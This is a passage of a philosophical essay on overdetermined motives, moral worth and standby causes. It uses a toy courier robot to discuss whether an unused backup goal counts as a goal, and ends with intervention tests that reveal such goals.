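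Henson set the last answer aside, although only that answer allows for a motive that could have produced the act but did not. He built two models from the others. On the *fitness-report model*, an act has moral worth if respect for duty was present and strong enough to produce the act by itself, whatever other motives the person had. On the *battle-citation model*, it has moral worth only if duty was the sole motive, so the credit is like a medal for winning a battle. Henson found the battle-citation model in Kant's *Groundwork* and the fitness-report model in his later work on virtue. He thought that this weakened Schiller's joke, because awarding medals for bravery does not oblige anyone to seek out battles.

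The fitness report depends on what would happen if the inclination were absent, so it gives the same result whether a sense of duty moved the shopkeeper or would have moved her only if honesty had stopped being profitable.

### Herman's reply

Barbara Herman replied in *On the Value of Acting from the Motive of Duty* (1981), asking what it means for a motive to be sufficient by itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shopkeeper's sense of duty favours honesty with a strength of 3, and the nuisance of counting out the right change counts against it with a strength of 1. While she has competitors, honesty is good for business, so her interest in profit also favours it, with a strength of 5. The total is 3 + 5 - 1 = 7, and she is honest. If honesty made no difference to her profits, the total would be 3 - 1 = 2 and she would still be honest, so duty is sufficient in Henson's sense.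 But if she cornered the market and could profit by cheating, her interest in profit would count against honesty instead. The total would be 3 - 5 - 1 = -3, and she would cheat.

Removing a motive is a weaker test than changing the circumstances so that it opposes the act. Herman concluded that the shopkeeper would get credit under the fitness report for honesty that was partly luck, since the same two motives would lead the shopkeeper to cheat in other circumstances.

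Herman thought that requiring duty to be strong enough to defeat any opposing inclination would confuse the worth of one act with the virtue of a whole character, as Banham's *Barbara Herman and Kant on Moral Worth* (2011) explains. Someone who would give way under a much greater temptation may still act well today. Nicol's *The Fate of Overdetermined Actions in Barbara Herman's Analysis* (2000) draws two requirements from the argument. It must be no accident that concern for duty leads to the right act, and the fact that a person would have failed in different circumstances must not cancel the worth of what they actually did.

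Herman's solution was to ask which motive the person acted on, rather than what each motive could do. If the shopkeeper gives the correct change because she owes it, the act has moral worth even if she is also glad that honesty pays. If she later cheats, she is acting on a different motive, and the earlier act keeps its moral worth.

Herman uses Kant's distinction between incentives and motives to explain how a motive can be present without moving anyone. An *incentive* is a consideration that could move the person. It becomes a motive only when she adopts it as her reason and includes it in her *maxim*, the principle she acts on. An act can therefore have several sufficient incentives but only one motive. Nicol objects that this leaves out the harder case, in which the shopkeeper adopts both profit and duty as her reasons. Herman denies that such an act has moral worth, so a kind shopkeeper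 who acts from both kindness and duty gets no moral credit, while a greedy one who overcomes her greed does.

Simmons (1989) argues in *Kant on Moral Worth* that Henson and Herman were both wrong to describe duty as a pull of a certain strength. Kant thought that everyone has incentives of duty and of self-love, and that good and evil people differ in which incentive they make a condition of acting on the other. A good shopkeeper's maxim is always to be honest, while an evil shopkeeper's is to be honest except when profit requires otherwise. When honesty is profitable, both give every customer the correct change. But the good shopkeeper ranks duty above self-love, as the major's order outranks the sergeant's, so no increase in profit would change what the good shopkeeper does.

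### Can a motive be present and do nothing?

Herman's solution works only if a person can have several motives and act from only one of them. *Doubts about Duty as a Secondary Motive* (Isserow, 2022) quotes an older objection by Lewis White Beck, who saw "an open contradiction" in saying that two motives would each lead to an act but that the person did it from only one. Noa Latham also denied that such a case makes sense, and concluded that an act has moral worth only when duty is the person's sole motive.

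Preemption shows that it is not contradictory to say that a motive would have led to an act but played no part in it. Assassin B would have killed the dictator if A hadn't, but only A killed him. Similarly, a motive that would lead to an act in other circumstances isn't necessarily affecting what the person does now.

The courier with the list has a step in its program that keeps the Ben goal inactive, but a defender of Latham could reply that people have no such step. If a shopkeeper wants to make money and knows that honesty is profitable, perhaps this always motivates her to some degree to be honest. She would then resemble Louis, who planted his bomb because he wanted both deaths. Showing that preemption is possible does not settle whether people's minds work this way.

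Ferguson (2012), in *Kant on Duty in the Groundwork*, asks whether an "always causal" view of motives is consistent with Kant's theory of freedom. If we adopt this view, both Herman's position and her objection to Henson fail. But Ferguson denies that we must then accept Latham's conclusion that duty has to be the only motive, and offers a criterion for deciding whether duty determined an act when other motives were also present. Latham could therefore be right about how motives cause acts even if this conclusion is wrong.

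Isserow instead objects that even if a person can feel sympathy without acting on it, this does not explain why acting out of sympathy can deserve credit. In Herman's account, sympathy has no influence on the choice. It is "screened off", a phrase Isserow takes from Ferguson. This is a serious problem for a theory of moral worth, but not for the idea of a reserve motive, which by definition has no influence on the present act.

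### Duty in the background

Some followers of Kant distinguish a *primary motive*, which moves the agent to act, from a *secondary motive*, which limits when the agent will act on other motives. They treat duty as a secondary motive. In Isserow's example, Beth helps John move house because he is her friend, but she would not if there were a disaster nearby and people needed her medical skills.

The view that duty can be a secondary motive is partly a response to Bernard Williams, who imagined a man choosing whether to save his wife or a stranger from drowning. If the man saves his wife only after satisfying himself that this is permissible, something seems wrong with his motives. On the secondary-motive view, he can act directly from love.

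Isserow describes two ways duty might guide an agent without being the primary motive. It might be a filter, which rules out wrong options before the agent chooses, or a bodyguard, which does nothing until the agent is about to do wrong. Isserow argues that the filter is too close to a primary motive to avoid Williams's objection, and that the bodyguard avoids the objection but cannot explain moral worth.

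Like a backup goal, a bodyguard is inactive most of the time, but a different kind of change activates it. Suppose the courier had a rule against crossing private gardens. If its usual route crossed none, the rule would have no effect on the trip, and making Ada unreachable might not reveal it. A tester would have to make the shortest route to her house cross a garden.

Duty can also produce an act by itself. Herman compares it with a concern for economy, which may stop someone from buying an expensive car. Course notes from Pomona College explain that thinking something is economical does not lead people to buy it if they do not want it, whereas thinking something is right can lead them to do it. Kant's grieving man helps others from duty once his sympathy has gone. Simmons describes a parent who feeds her child out of love but would do it on principle if love failed. In these cases duty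 is a reserve motive in the full sense, the role Philip Pettit gives to self-interest.

If the parent acted on her reserve motive, she would still feed the same child, so even a close observer might see no difference. A courier acting on the backup goal would deliver the parcel to someone else.

### The politician at the food bank

Fearnley (2022, *Philosophical Studies*) returns to what a person would do in other circumstances. The paper starts from the view that people deserve praise for a right act if they did it for the reasons that make it right. In one example, a politician volunteers at a food bank both to relieve suffering and to help her career, and either motive would have been enough on its own. Does she deserve praise?

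Fearnley considers three answers:

- *All* such acts have moral worth, provided that one of the motives is a good one.
- *None* of them do.
- *Some* of them do.

"All" is a problematic answer because the politician's two motives may agree only by luck. Suppose she learns that the newspapers will not praise her but call her a hypocrite, because her welfare reforms drove people to food banks. If she would then stay at home, her concern for the poor led her to volunteer only because volunteering also happened to help her career. "None" is too strict because it denies credit to someone who helps a friend move house both because she promised to and because she enjoys helping.

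Fearnley therefore accepts "some" and adds a condition. The good motive must actually move the person, and it must also be robust enough to move her to do the right thing in a range of other situations. Once she meets this threshold, she deserves more praise the more of these situations she would act well in.

This robustness is different from strength. In another of Fearnley's examples, Kirke and Lola each give a £500 bonus to charity. Kirke's desire to do good has a strength of 50, and Kirke's desire to keep the money has a strength of 49. Lola's desire to do good has a strength of only 40, but she has no desire to keep the money. An extra temptation of 2 would stop Kirke from giving, but not Lola.

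Fearnley applies the condition to *normal* situations, those in which things go as they usually do and as they are supposed to. Hostile press coverage of a politician is common, and journalists are supposed to scrutinise politicians, so situations with such coverage count. If the politician would stay at home in many of them, she deserves no praise. *Nearby* situations, those most like what actually happened, are a less suitable choice because a small change can make an act much harder. Suppose Aisha runs a marathon for charity. If a shoelace had been lying differently, she might have fallen at the start, broken her ankle and dropped out. This hardly counts against her for running, and Fearnley's condition excludes it because breaking an ankle at the start of a race is rare.

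Aisha's case also matters for testing, because someone who broke her ankle to find out why she was running would mainly learn how much pain she could bear. But the appeal to normality has the same weakness as Hitchcock's appeal to defaults in causation, since both require somebody to decide what is normal.

### Does robustness ask too much?

Isserow (2019), in *Moral Worth and Doing the Right Thing by Accident*, argues that philosophers have been trying to meet two conflicting demands. They want praiseworthy acts to be right by more than accident, which seems to require robustness, but they also want only the person's actual motives to count. In an example by Julia Markovits, a dog-lover risks her life to save a group of strangers, though she would have left them if her dog had needed rescuing too. Most people would still praise the rescue.

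Paulina Sliwa agrees that it is unreasonable to require people to act rightly "no matter what", but thinks good intentions can be too unreliable. In one example, Jean drives a friend to a meeting to save the friend from embarrassment. The question is whether Jean would also have killed the friend's former boyfriend if that had been the only way to prevent the embarrassment. Isserow replies that few people want to help so indiscriminately, and that the real worry is that nothing in the motive rules out the killing.

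A desire to do one's duty has the same problem, since a person may be mistaken about what duty requires. Sliwa therefore requires the person to *know* that the act is right, arguing that this would connect the motive to right action more stably in other circumstances. Isserow objects that this brings back a robustness requirement. Isserow requires only that the person act competently from morally relevant concerns.

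Fearnley responds to the dog-lover case by arguing that dogs and strangers rarely need rescuing at the same moment, so that situation is not normal and does not count. This makes the condition less demanding, but it does not answer the objection that what people would do in other situations is irrelevant to what they did in this one.

Some of this disagreement is about how to weigh two kinds of motive. Sorensen (2014), in *Counterfactual Situations and Moral Worth*, calls the motives a person has in the actual situation *manifest* and those the person would have in other situations *modal*. Oskar Schindler, who saved hundreds of Jewish workers during the Second World War, had manifest motives for the rescue, but he may or may not have had them in most other situations. Sorensen thinks that both kinds affect how much praise Schindler deserves, but that the manifest ones matter more. Someone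 trying to identify a goal needs to distinguish the two kinds without having to decide their moral weight.

### What moves an agent and what would win

It is tempting to identify the operative motive by setting two motives against each other and seeing which wins. This works for the courier, because it always pursues the most valuable outcome it can reach. It does not work for every agent. Consider four shopkeepers who are all honest while honesty pays:

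| How she decides | What moves her while honesty pays | If honesty makes no difference to profit | If cheating pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks what duty requires, and considers profit only if duty leaves the choice open | Duty | Honest | Honest |
| Asks what pays, and considers duty only if profit leaves the choice open | Profit | Honest | Cheats |
| Adds the two pulls together, with profit the stronger | Both | Honest | Cheats |
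| Asks what pays, but lets duty decide if profit leaves the choice open or favours something wrong | Profit | Honest | Honest |

Making profit irrelevant shows only that duty would be enough by itself to keep each of the four shopkeepers honest. Making cheating profitable separates the two who would stay honest from the two who would cheat. Neither test distinguishes between the two who would stay honest, one of whom acts from duty and the other from profit, or between the two who would cheat, one of whom acts from profit and the other from both motives.

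Asking the shopkeepers about their motives may not help, since Kant thought that people could never be certain of their own. How long they take to decide might be more informative. One shopkeeper normally decides by profit alone and considers duty only when honesty stops affecting profit. She may then take longer than usual, as the courier with the list does when Ada drops out, because she has an extra step that the shopkeeper who starts with duty does not.

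## Whether a preempted backup goal counts as a goal

On a normal day the courier takes its parcel to Ada and does nothing for Ben, though it would serve Ben if it could not reach Ada. People can agree on these facts and still disagree about whether serving Ben is one of the courier's goals that day.

There are four main answers. The first is that a goal has to guide what the agent is doing now, so serving Ben is not a goal until Ada drops out. The second is that a goal is a standing state, which an agent can have without acting on it, just as people still want things while asleep. Philip Pettit's work on self-interest suggests a third answer, a compromise in which the backup explains why the agent's behaviour is so hard to disrupt, but not what the agent does. The fourth is that the courier has only one ranking of outcomes, with Ada first and Ben second, so serving Ben is not a separate goal.

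Whether a preempted backup goal counts as a goal is partly a choice of words, but the answers also lead to different predictions about an agent that is unsure whether it can achieve its first goal. In one federal criminal case, a man's guilt depended on a version of this question.

### Goals that guide behaviour now

The argument for leaving Ben out is short:

1. A goal is an outcome that guides what an agent does.
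2. While Ada is within reach, the outcome of Ben getting the parcel guides nothing that the courier does.
3. So while Ada is within reach, serving Ben is not one of the courier's goals.

This keeps goals tied to explaining particular acts. If someone asks why the courier went north this morning, the right answer is that it was delivering to Ada. Mentioning Ben would be a mistake, like naming assassin B when someone asks who killed the dictator. Herman relied on the same point when she distinguished the incentives a person has from the motive they act on.

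But the argument rules out too many goals. All day the traveller wants to get home, yet nothing she does at her desk at noon is a step towards getting there. If goals have to guide behaviour, she has no goal of getting home until she leaves for the station.

A defender can reply that "goal" means only what an agent is currently pursuing, and that words such as "desire" and "priority" cover what it cares about the rest of the time. This is a reasonable way to talk, but it postpones the problem. Suppose another robot cares only about Ada. It and the courier make the same trip this morning, but if Ada were away, the courier would go to Ben and the other robot would stay at home. The two already differ in some way this morning, and if we call the difference a desire, we still have to explain what it is to have a desire and not act on it.

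### Goals as standing states

Philosophers call a mental state *occurrent* if it is active at the moment and *standing* if it is not. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Eve believes that birds are cute. Her belief may be occurrent while she watches a sparrow take a dust bath, and it is standing when she is thinking about something else. Most beliefs are standing at any given time, since a person can actively think about only a few at once (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Belief*, 2006).

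Desires can be standing too. On the most common theory in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. Janet can want a yellow mango while she is asleep, or while she wants something else more, because she would get one if nothing interfered. If goals are like desires in this respect, the courier has the goal of serving Ben all along, because it is disposed to do what it believes will get him the parcel, and only the more valuable trip to Ada stops it.

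The comparison with Janet is not exact. She would presumably still be pleased if someone handed her a mango while she was busy with something she wanted more. But once Ada has her parcel, the robot does not value Ben getting one, so it would not take him a second parcel if it had one. The robot is disposed to bring it about that Ben gets a parcel if Ada gets none, so the condition is part of its standing goal.

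Agents also have many dispositions that do not seem to be goals. A woman with a stutter is disposed to stutter but does not want to, which is why the theory mentions what the agent believes. Even this may not be enough, because, as Dennis Stampe pointed out, a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will lose the point may become disposed to serve that way out of nerves. Any flexible agent would also pursue countless outcomes if its situation changed. The traveller would look for a plaster if she cut her finger on the train door, but it would be odd to call finding a plaster one of her goals today.

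In 1994 the philosopher Robert Audi drew a distinction that helps with this problem, between having a belief and being disposed to form one. Most people have never considered whether a piano weighs more than a teaspoon. They would say yes at once if asked, but on Audi's view this does not show that they already believed it. They may only have been disposed to form the belief. Audi compared a belief that someone has but is not thinking about to something in a computer's memory that is not on the screen. He compared a disposition to form a belief to a result that the computer would still have to calculate.

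We can apply this to two couriers. One has a memory entry for serving Ben if Ada is unreachable. The other has no entry about Ben, only a general instruction not to waste parcels. If Ada drops out, the second courier searches the district for whoever would get the most use from the parcel, currently Ben.

Both robots go to Ben when Ada is away. But the robot with the entry has a standing goal of serving Ben, while the robot that searches has a standing goal of not wasting parcels and is only disposed to form the goal of serving Ben. They would therefore act differently if Cleo, who has more use for the parcel than Ben, moved into the district. With Ada away, the robot that searches would go to Cleo, while the robot with the entry would still go to Ben.

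Philosophers disagree about whether storage matters in itself. Eric Schwitzgebel holds that to believe something is to have the right pattern of dispositions, whatever mechanism produces them. In *Against dispositionalism*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) argue instead that a belief is a relation to a structured mental representation, and that this relation depends on how people acquire, store and change their beliefs. If the same is true of goals, only the robot with the entry has the goal of serving Ben. But Schwitzgebel's view could also distinguish the two robots, because they would respond differently to Cleo. The two views need not disagree unless the robots would behave alike in every situation, and no behavioural test could tell such robots apart.

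Other theories of desire give different answers. On one theory, a desire is a state whose function is to produce action. A stored entry for serving Ben would then count as a desire even if the robot never used it, just as a fire extinguisher is for putting out fires even if it is never used. T. M. Scanlon describes a kind of desire in which the thought of something keeps occurring to a person in a favourable light. The courier that works down a list never gets as far as Ben, so it has no desire of this kind to serve him. The courier that finishes both plans before comparing them may have one, since it considers serving him on every trip.

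There is therefore good reason to count a backup as a goal if the agent has already stored it, but not if the agent would have to invent it. Calling a stored backup a standing goal helps describe how two agents differ when they are doing the same thing, but it does not explain why either agent is doing it.

### Standby causes

Pettit (2000), in *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes*, gives an inactive motive a different explanatory role. Economists often assume that people act in their own interest, even outside markets. But when people help a friend, vote or return a phone call, they seem to be thinking about friendship or good manners, or not thinking much at all. The economist Gary Becker suggested that people may calculate unconsciously. Pettit finds it hard to believe that they do this all the time, and proposes that self-interest is only *virtually* present.

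On this model, people mostly follow custom and habit, but certain signals act as alarm bells. The situation may be unfamiliar, or similar to one in which they did badly, or they may notice that others in their position are doing better. They then consider their own interests and usually, though not always, act on them. Some people need a stronger signal than others. Until they get one, self-interest is a *standby cause*, which has no effect on what they do but would keep a pattern of behaviour going if the present cause failed.

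Pettit argues that a standby cause can explain why a pattern is *resilient*, meaning that it would continue even if circumstances changed. He accepts that such a cause cannot explain why the pattern began or why it continues from day to day. He imagines a ball rolling in a straight line with small posts on either side. Nothing is pushing the ball off course, so the posts do not explain why it is rolling straight. But they would send it back if something did push it, so they explain why its course is reliable.

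Biology has similar explanations. R. A. Fisher explained why many species have equal numbers of males and females by pointing out that if either sex became rarer, parents who had more offspring of that sex would gain a reproductive advantage. This would restore the balance, however it first came about.

Pettit reads Lewis's theory of conventions in the same way. Lewis explained conventions such as driving on the right by the benefit of coordinating, but accepted that most people follow them out of habit. He argued that the habit can still be rational, because conscious reasoning would immediately override it if it stopped serving the person's desires. Pettit concludes that the benefit of coordinating is a standby cause of driving on the right and explains why the convention is so stable.

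In the same-road version of the courier case, the Ben goal has the same role as the posts. It does not help to send the robot north this morning, but it explains why the robot would still go north if Ada were away. In the split-road version, the Ben goal would send the robot south if Ada were away, so the delivery of the parcel to somebody is resilient, but the trip north is not. A backup goal can therefore explain why one feature of an agent's behaviour is reliable without explaining another. It may also explain past behaviour, since a goal that is inactive today may have guided last week's trip, when Ada was on holiday.

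One could object that a standby goal is never entirely inactive. An alarm can ring at the right moment only if something is always watching for danger, and if it is watching on behalf of the person's interests, self-interest is already active. A defender of Pettit can accept that the watching is real but deny that it guides the act. The courier with the list has to check before every trip whether Ada is reachable. But on a day when she is, it would make the same trip even if a programmer had deleted its instructions for her absence.

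There is less evidence that people have such alarms. Pettit treats this as an empirical question but relies on a long tradition in political thought that holds that few people resist temptation for long, going back to Plato's story of a ring of invisibility. A practice's resilience alone would not show that self-interest was the standby cause, since, as Pettit grants, people might also return to the practice because they thought it morally justified.

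Critics have also questioned whether the model does what Pettit intended. Tieffenbach (2016), in *The virtual reality of the invisible hand*, finds it helpful for understanding invisible-hand explanations, in which people pursuing their own interests produce a result that none of them planned. But Tieffenbach doubts that it reconciles the economist's picture of the mind with the ordinary one. *Rationality and Self-Interest in Pettit's Model of Virtual Reality* (2013), a London School of Economics dissertation, criticises the idea of virtual control by self-interest, which Pettit put forward in *The virtual reality of homo economicus* (1995). According to the dissertation, the few earlier commentators had mostly discussed resilience instead.

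These criticisms are mainly about whether self-interest has this role in people. They matter less for the courier robot, because an engineer can look in its program for a standby goal. Pettit's idea then helps explain why the robot's behaviour is reliable, but not why it made today's trip.

### A single ranking

The argument that the courier has only one goal is that its values do not change when Ada goes away. Delivering to her is still worth 10, and delivering to Ben is still worth 6 if she gets nothing. Only the available options have changed, and the courier still chooses the best of them. Similarly, someone who orders soup because the restaurant has run out of fish has the same preferences as before. If we identify an agent's goal with the values it is trying to satisfy, the courier has the same goal throughout, and "backup goal" is just a name for the option it ranks second.

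This describes the courier well, but some agents really do switch between goals. The difference appears in the split-road version when the robot is sure that Ben is at home but unsure about Ada. If *p* is the probability that she is reachable, going north is worth 10*p* - 1 on average and going south is worth 5. As before, a courier with a single ranking goes north if *p* is above 0.6 and south if it is below, and never stays at home.

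A courier's Ben goal might instead become active only when *p* is exactly 0. Until then, the courier gives Ben no weight and compares 10*p* - 1 with 0. It goes north if *p* is above 0.1, stays at home if *p* is between 0 and 0.1, and goes south if *p* is 0.

| Probability that Ada is reachable | Value of going north | Value of going south | Courier with a single ranking | Courier that switches at 0 |
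|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 5 | North | North |
| 0.7 | 6 | 5 | North | North |
| 0.3 | 2 | 5 | South | North |
| 0.05 | -0.5 | 5 | South | Stays |
| 0 | -1 | 5 | South | South |

Strangely, the switching courier stays at home when it has a one-in-twenty chance of finding Ada and sets out once it learns that it has no chance. But a courier with a list would do the same if it moved on to Ben only after ruling Ada out completely. The two robots make the same choices when Ada is certainly reachable (*p* = 1) and when she is certainly unreachable (*p* = 0), so a tester who tried only those cases could not tell the robots apart.

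A defender of the single ranking cannot explain the switching courier's choices by choosing other fixed values for serving Ben and staying at home. Whichever value is higher will be higher whatever *p* is, but the switching courier prefers staying at home when *p* is 0.05 and serving Ben when *p* is 0.

It can work if we describe the outcomes in more detail. Suppose that serving Ben when Ada was reachable counts as a slight to her and subtracts 101 from the outcome's value. Going south is then worth 5 - 101*p*, which is -25.3 when *p* is 0.3, -0.05 when *p* is 0.05, and 5 when *p* is 0. A courier with these values would make every choice in the last column of the table.

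The match still isn't perfect. When *p* is 0.01, this courier goes south, while the switching courier stays at home. The slight would have to subtract more than 500 to keep it at home, and more than 5,000 when *p* is 0.001. No finite number is enough for every value of *p*. Even to match the table, the robot has to mind slighting Ada about ten times as much as it values serving her. It is simpler to say that it has two goals and a switch.

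An agent might also switch before its first goal becomes impossible, just as Pettit's alarm bells may ring before any harm is done. A courier that switched to Ben whenever *p* fell below 0.6 would make the same choices as the courier with a single ranking, unless Ben's parcel became less valuable. If serving Ben is worth *v*, a single ranking favours going south when 10*p* - 1 is less than *v* - 1, so the threshold for *p* is *v*/10. Lowering *v* from 6 to 3 lowers this threshold from 0.6 to 0.3. When *p* is 0.5, the courier with a single ranking would then go north, while the courier with a fixed switch would still go south.

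A single ranking, where it fits, is the most useful description for predicting what an agent will do, because it covers uncertain cases and changes in value that a list of goals does not. It is less useful for explaining a particular act, because two robots with the same ranking may reach their choices in different ways. One may never consider Ben on a day when the other draws up a complete plan to serve him.

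### Conditional intentions

People sometimes decide in advance what they will do if their first plan fails. Philosophers call the result a *conditional intention*. It is more than a preference for the second-best outcome, because the person has already committed to a course of action.

"If Ada is away, the courier will serve Ben" can mean two things, which Ferrero (2009), in *Conditional Intentions*, calls the external and internal readings of the condition. On the external reading, the courier does not yet intend to serve Ben but will form this intention if Ada is away. On the internal reading, it already intends to serve Ben if Ada is away. Only the internal reading describes a conditional intention. Audi draws a similar distinction between being disposed to form a belief and already having one.

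Ferrero argues that a conditional intention is in full force even before its condition is met. The agent must make any necessary preparations and must not make conflicting plans. A courier robot that intended to serve Ben if Ada was away would keep his address and charge its battery enough for the road south, even on a morning when it expected Ada to be home. Someone who thinks that goals have to guide present behaviour could accept that serving Ben was one of the robot's goals, since it would explain why the robot had charged its battery. If no preparation is necessary, the intention is what Ferrero calls "practically idle", and an observer could not detect it until Ada was away.

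Ferrero also denies that people carry out a conditional intention by preventing its condition from being met. A nurse who intends to change a patient's dressing if he is still alive tomorrow does not carry out this intention by killing him. The intention becomes moot, because it no longer applies to any situation. The courier's intention to serve Ben likewise becomes moot when Ada gets her parcel.

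The condition still matters after the agent has started to act. In Ferrero's example from Mozart's opera *Don Giovanni*, Masetto intends to beat Don Giovanni if he tries to seduce Masetto's fiancée. If Masetto sets out to beat him and then learns that Don Giovanni made no attempt, he is no longer committed to going on. Similarly, a courier on its way to Ben with a conditional intention would not be committed to continuing if it learned that Ada had been at home all along. If it had instead acquired a new goal of serving Ben, it might carry on.

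Ferrero (2016), in *Pro-Tempore Disjunctive Intentions*, describes a case very similar to a backup goal. A traveller settles on going to a conference in Italy and intends to go to a festival in Austria only if Italy becomes impossible or inadvisable. While Italy is still feasible, the traveller need not take any steps towards Austria, but risks finding later that going there has become more expensive or impossible. This seems less demanding than the 2009 account, which would require a traveller with a conditional intention to go to Austria to make any preparations that could not wait.

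The traveller could instead keep both trips open until it becomes clear which is better. Neither would then be a backup, because the traveller would be working towards both. Richard Holton thinks people in this position have several *partial intentions*. In his example, a man wants to clear a fallen tree and might lever it, saw it, drag it or pay a company to remove it. Ferrero replies that the man has one full intention with a complicated content, and that this explains more, such as why he may phone the company now because he will be busy later preparing the other options. This disagreement resembles the one about whether the courier has two goals or one ranking. Part of Ferrero's case is similar too, because he argues that a separate attitude towards each option leaves out how the options fit together.

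The philosopher Kirk Ludwig (2015) has a narrower view of conditional intentions. In *What are Conditional Intentions?*, he describes them as commitments to contingency plans, where the agent does not yet know whether the condition will be met but can find out without too much trouble. Ferrero thinks almost every intention has unstated conditions, since hardly anyone intends to do something no matter what. In *Reply to Ferrero*, Ludwig argues against treating people's reasons for an intention as part of its content. If Ferrero is right, even the intention to serve Ada is conditional, so serving Ben cannot be ruled out as a goal just because the courier would do it only under certain conditions.

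### Intent to harm if necessary

In *Holloway v. United States* (1999), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether a conditional intention is enough for guilt. Holloway and an armed accomplice had followed drivers until they parked. The accomplice then pointed a gun at the driver and demanded the keys. The accomplice testified that they had planned to steal the cars without hurting anyone, but that he would have used the gun if a driver had given him a "hard time". Holloway punched one driver who hesitated, but there was no other violence. The federal law against carjacking required an "intent to cause death or serious bodily harm".

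The Court upheld Holloway's conviction by seven votes to two. It ruled that an intent to harm the driver if necessary was sufficient, and that the test was the carjacker's state of mind when he demanded or took control of the car, whatever the driver then did. The prosecution had to prove that the defendant would at least have tried to kill or seriously harm the driver if that had been necessary to get the car, so an empty threat was not enough.

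The majority relied partly on an Illinois case from 1912, in which a union organiser pointed a gun at a worker and threatened to kill him unless he took off his overalls and stopped work. They also cited the Model Penal Code, an influential set of model criminal laws, under which a conditional purpose counts unless the condition rules out the harm the law is meant to prevent. Someone who picks up an umbrella meaning to keep it only if it is their own does not intend to steal, because the condition rules out theft. A carjacker's willingness to spare a driver who gives up the car does not rule out the harm that the carjacking law is meant to prevent.

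Justice Antonin Scalia argued in dissent that, in ordinary English, people do not "intend" to do something if they hope they will never have to. If a friend is seriously ill, nobody says "I intend to go to his funeral next week". By this standard, agents would rarely intend to pursue their backup goals, since they usually hope their first goal will succeed. But people can firmly decide to do something while hoping they won't have to. Masetto would much rather Don Giovanni left his fiancée alone, but he fully intends to beat him if he doesn't.

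Harming the driver was strictly a backup plan, not a backup goal, because it would have been another way of getting the same car. Another of Scalia's examples is closer to a backup goal. A man buys cocaine for his own use and tells his wife not to worry about the expense, because he could resell it if they urgently needed money. He then uses it all himself. Scalia thought it would be absurd to convict him of possession with intent to distribute, and feared that accepting conditional intent in general would lead to such convictions.

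One way to avoid the result is to deny that the man had a conditional intention. He had noticed that he could sell the cocaine, but he may not have decided to. Ferrero describes a similar case, in which Donna Anna is inclined to kill Don Giovanni if he murdered her father but wants to think it over first. She does not yet have even a conditional intention. The accomplice, however, had a gun in his hand and had decided what he would do if a driver resisted.

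This suggests that responsibility depends less on whether a backup goal is guiding an agent's behaviour than on whether the agent has adopted it. The case gives this only limited support, because the ruling was about the wording of one statute. Courts in several states had rejected conditional intent, and Justice Clarence Thomas, who also dissented, thought the legal tradition behind it was not settled enough for the Court to assume Congress had it in mind.

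Scalia also warned that juries would have to guess what a defendant had planned to do in a situation that he hoped would not arise and might never have thought about. In Holloway's case, the jury had the accomplice's testimony. Without such evidence, the most direct way to find out what backup goal an agent has is to create the situation in which it would act on it. Unlike a court trying a carjacker, someone testing a robot can do this.

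## Revealing backup goals by a sequence of interventions

A tester has to put Ada out of reach to create the situation in which the courier would serve Ben. In the split-road version this is enough, because the courier then turns south. In the same-road version the courier goes north as before, so the tester needs a second intervention, made while Ada is still away, to find out why.

### Blocking one goal and guaranteeing the next

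Guaranteeing Ben's parcel on a normal day doesn't change what the robot does. Once the tester has blocked Ada, however, serving Ben is the active goal, so the guarantee test works on it. With Ada away and Ben's parcel guaranteed, the robot gets 5 by going north and 6 by staying at home, so it stays at home.

This *block-then-guarantee test* has two steps:

1. Block the active goal's outcome, and see whether the agent carries on.
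2. If it does, keep the block in place, guarantee the outcome of the suspected backup goal, and see whether the agent stops.

A tester could mistake the courier for a simpler robot that wants only to serve Ada, one that wants only to serve Ben, or one that values travelling north so highly that the trip is always worth making.

| What the tester does | Courier | Wants only Ada | Wants only Ben | Wants to travel north |
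|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | North | North | North | North |
| Guarantees Ada | Stays | Stays | North | North |
| Blocks Ada | North | Stays | North | North |
| Blocks Ada, guarantees Ben | Stays | Stays | Stays | North |
| Blocks both | Stays | Stays | Stays | North |

If the robot stays at home when the tester guarantees Ada's parcel, it is neither the one that wants only Ben nor the one that wants to travel north. If it still sets out when the tester blocks Ada, it is not the one that wants only Ada. These two interventions exclude all three rivals, but they do not show that Ben is the backup. A robot that would use a charging point to the north if it could not serve Ada would give the same two results. The tester can distinguish that robot from the courier by guaranteeing Ben's parcel while Ada is away, since only the robot that wants to recharge would still go north.

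Blocking both customers can reveal a further backup goal. Suppose a third customer, Cleo, also lives to the north, and serving her is worth 3 if neither Ada nor Ben gets a parcel. When Ada is blocked and Ben's parcel is guaranteed, serving Cleo adds nothing, so the robot stays at home and its behavior doesn't reveal this goal. When both are blocked, a trip to Cleo is worth 3 - 1 = 2, so the robot goes north. The tester can then guarantee Cleo's parcel to check that she is the reason for the trip.

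### Which goal comes first

The blocking tests in the table would have given the same results if Ben had been the active goal and Ada the backup. If the tester removes either customer, the robot goes north for the other, and it stays at home only when both are away. The order in which the tester removes them makes no difference.

Guarantees can reveal the priority. The next table compares the courier with two robots. One has the values for Ada and Ben swapped. For the other, a delivery to either customer is worth 10 and a second delivery adds nothing.

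| What the tester does | Ada first, Ben in reserve | Ben first, Ada in reserve | Either will do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks Ada | North | North | North |
| Blocks Ben | North | North | North |
| Blocks both | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Guarantees Ada | Stays | North | Stays |
| Guarantees Ben | North | Stays | Stays |

With Ben's parcel guaranteed, the courier still sets out, because a trip to Ada is worth 9 and staying at home only 6. It would not set out if the improvement were small. If serving Ben were worth 9.5, the robot would stay at home whichever delivery the tester guaranteed, just like a robot for which either customer will do. To reveal a preference worth only 0.5, the tester would have to make the trip easy enough to subtract less than 0.5.

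### How many interventions it takes

Backup goals are easier to reveal when each outcome calls for a different action. Suppose a courier robot has five customers on five roads and ranks them in a fixed order. On a normal day it goes to Ada. In revealed preference theory, which economists use to infer people's preferences from their choices, the simplest rule is that a chosen option is at least as good as every other option in the set (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Preferences*). By this rule, the trip shows that Ada ranks above the other four customers, but not how those four compare with one another or whether the robot would serve any of them.

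The tester can find out by removing Ada, then whoever the robot turns to next, and so on. After four removals only one customer is left, and the robot either goes to that customer or stays at home. In general, *n* - 1 removals reveal the order of *n* outcomes. The order is already known before the last removal, which only tests whether the agent would pursue the lowest outcome at all.

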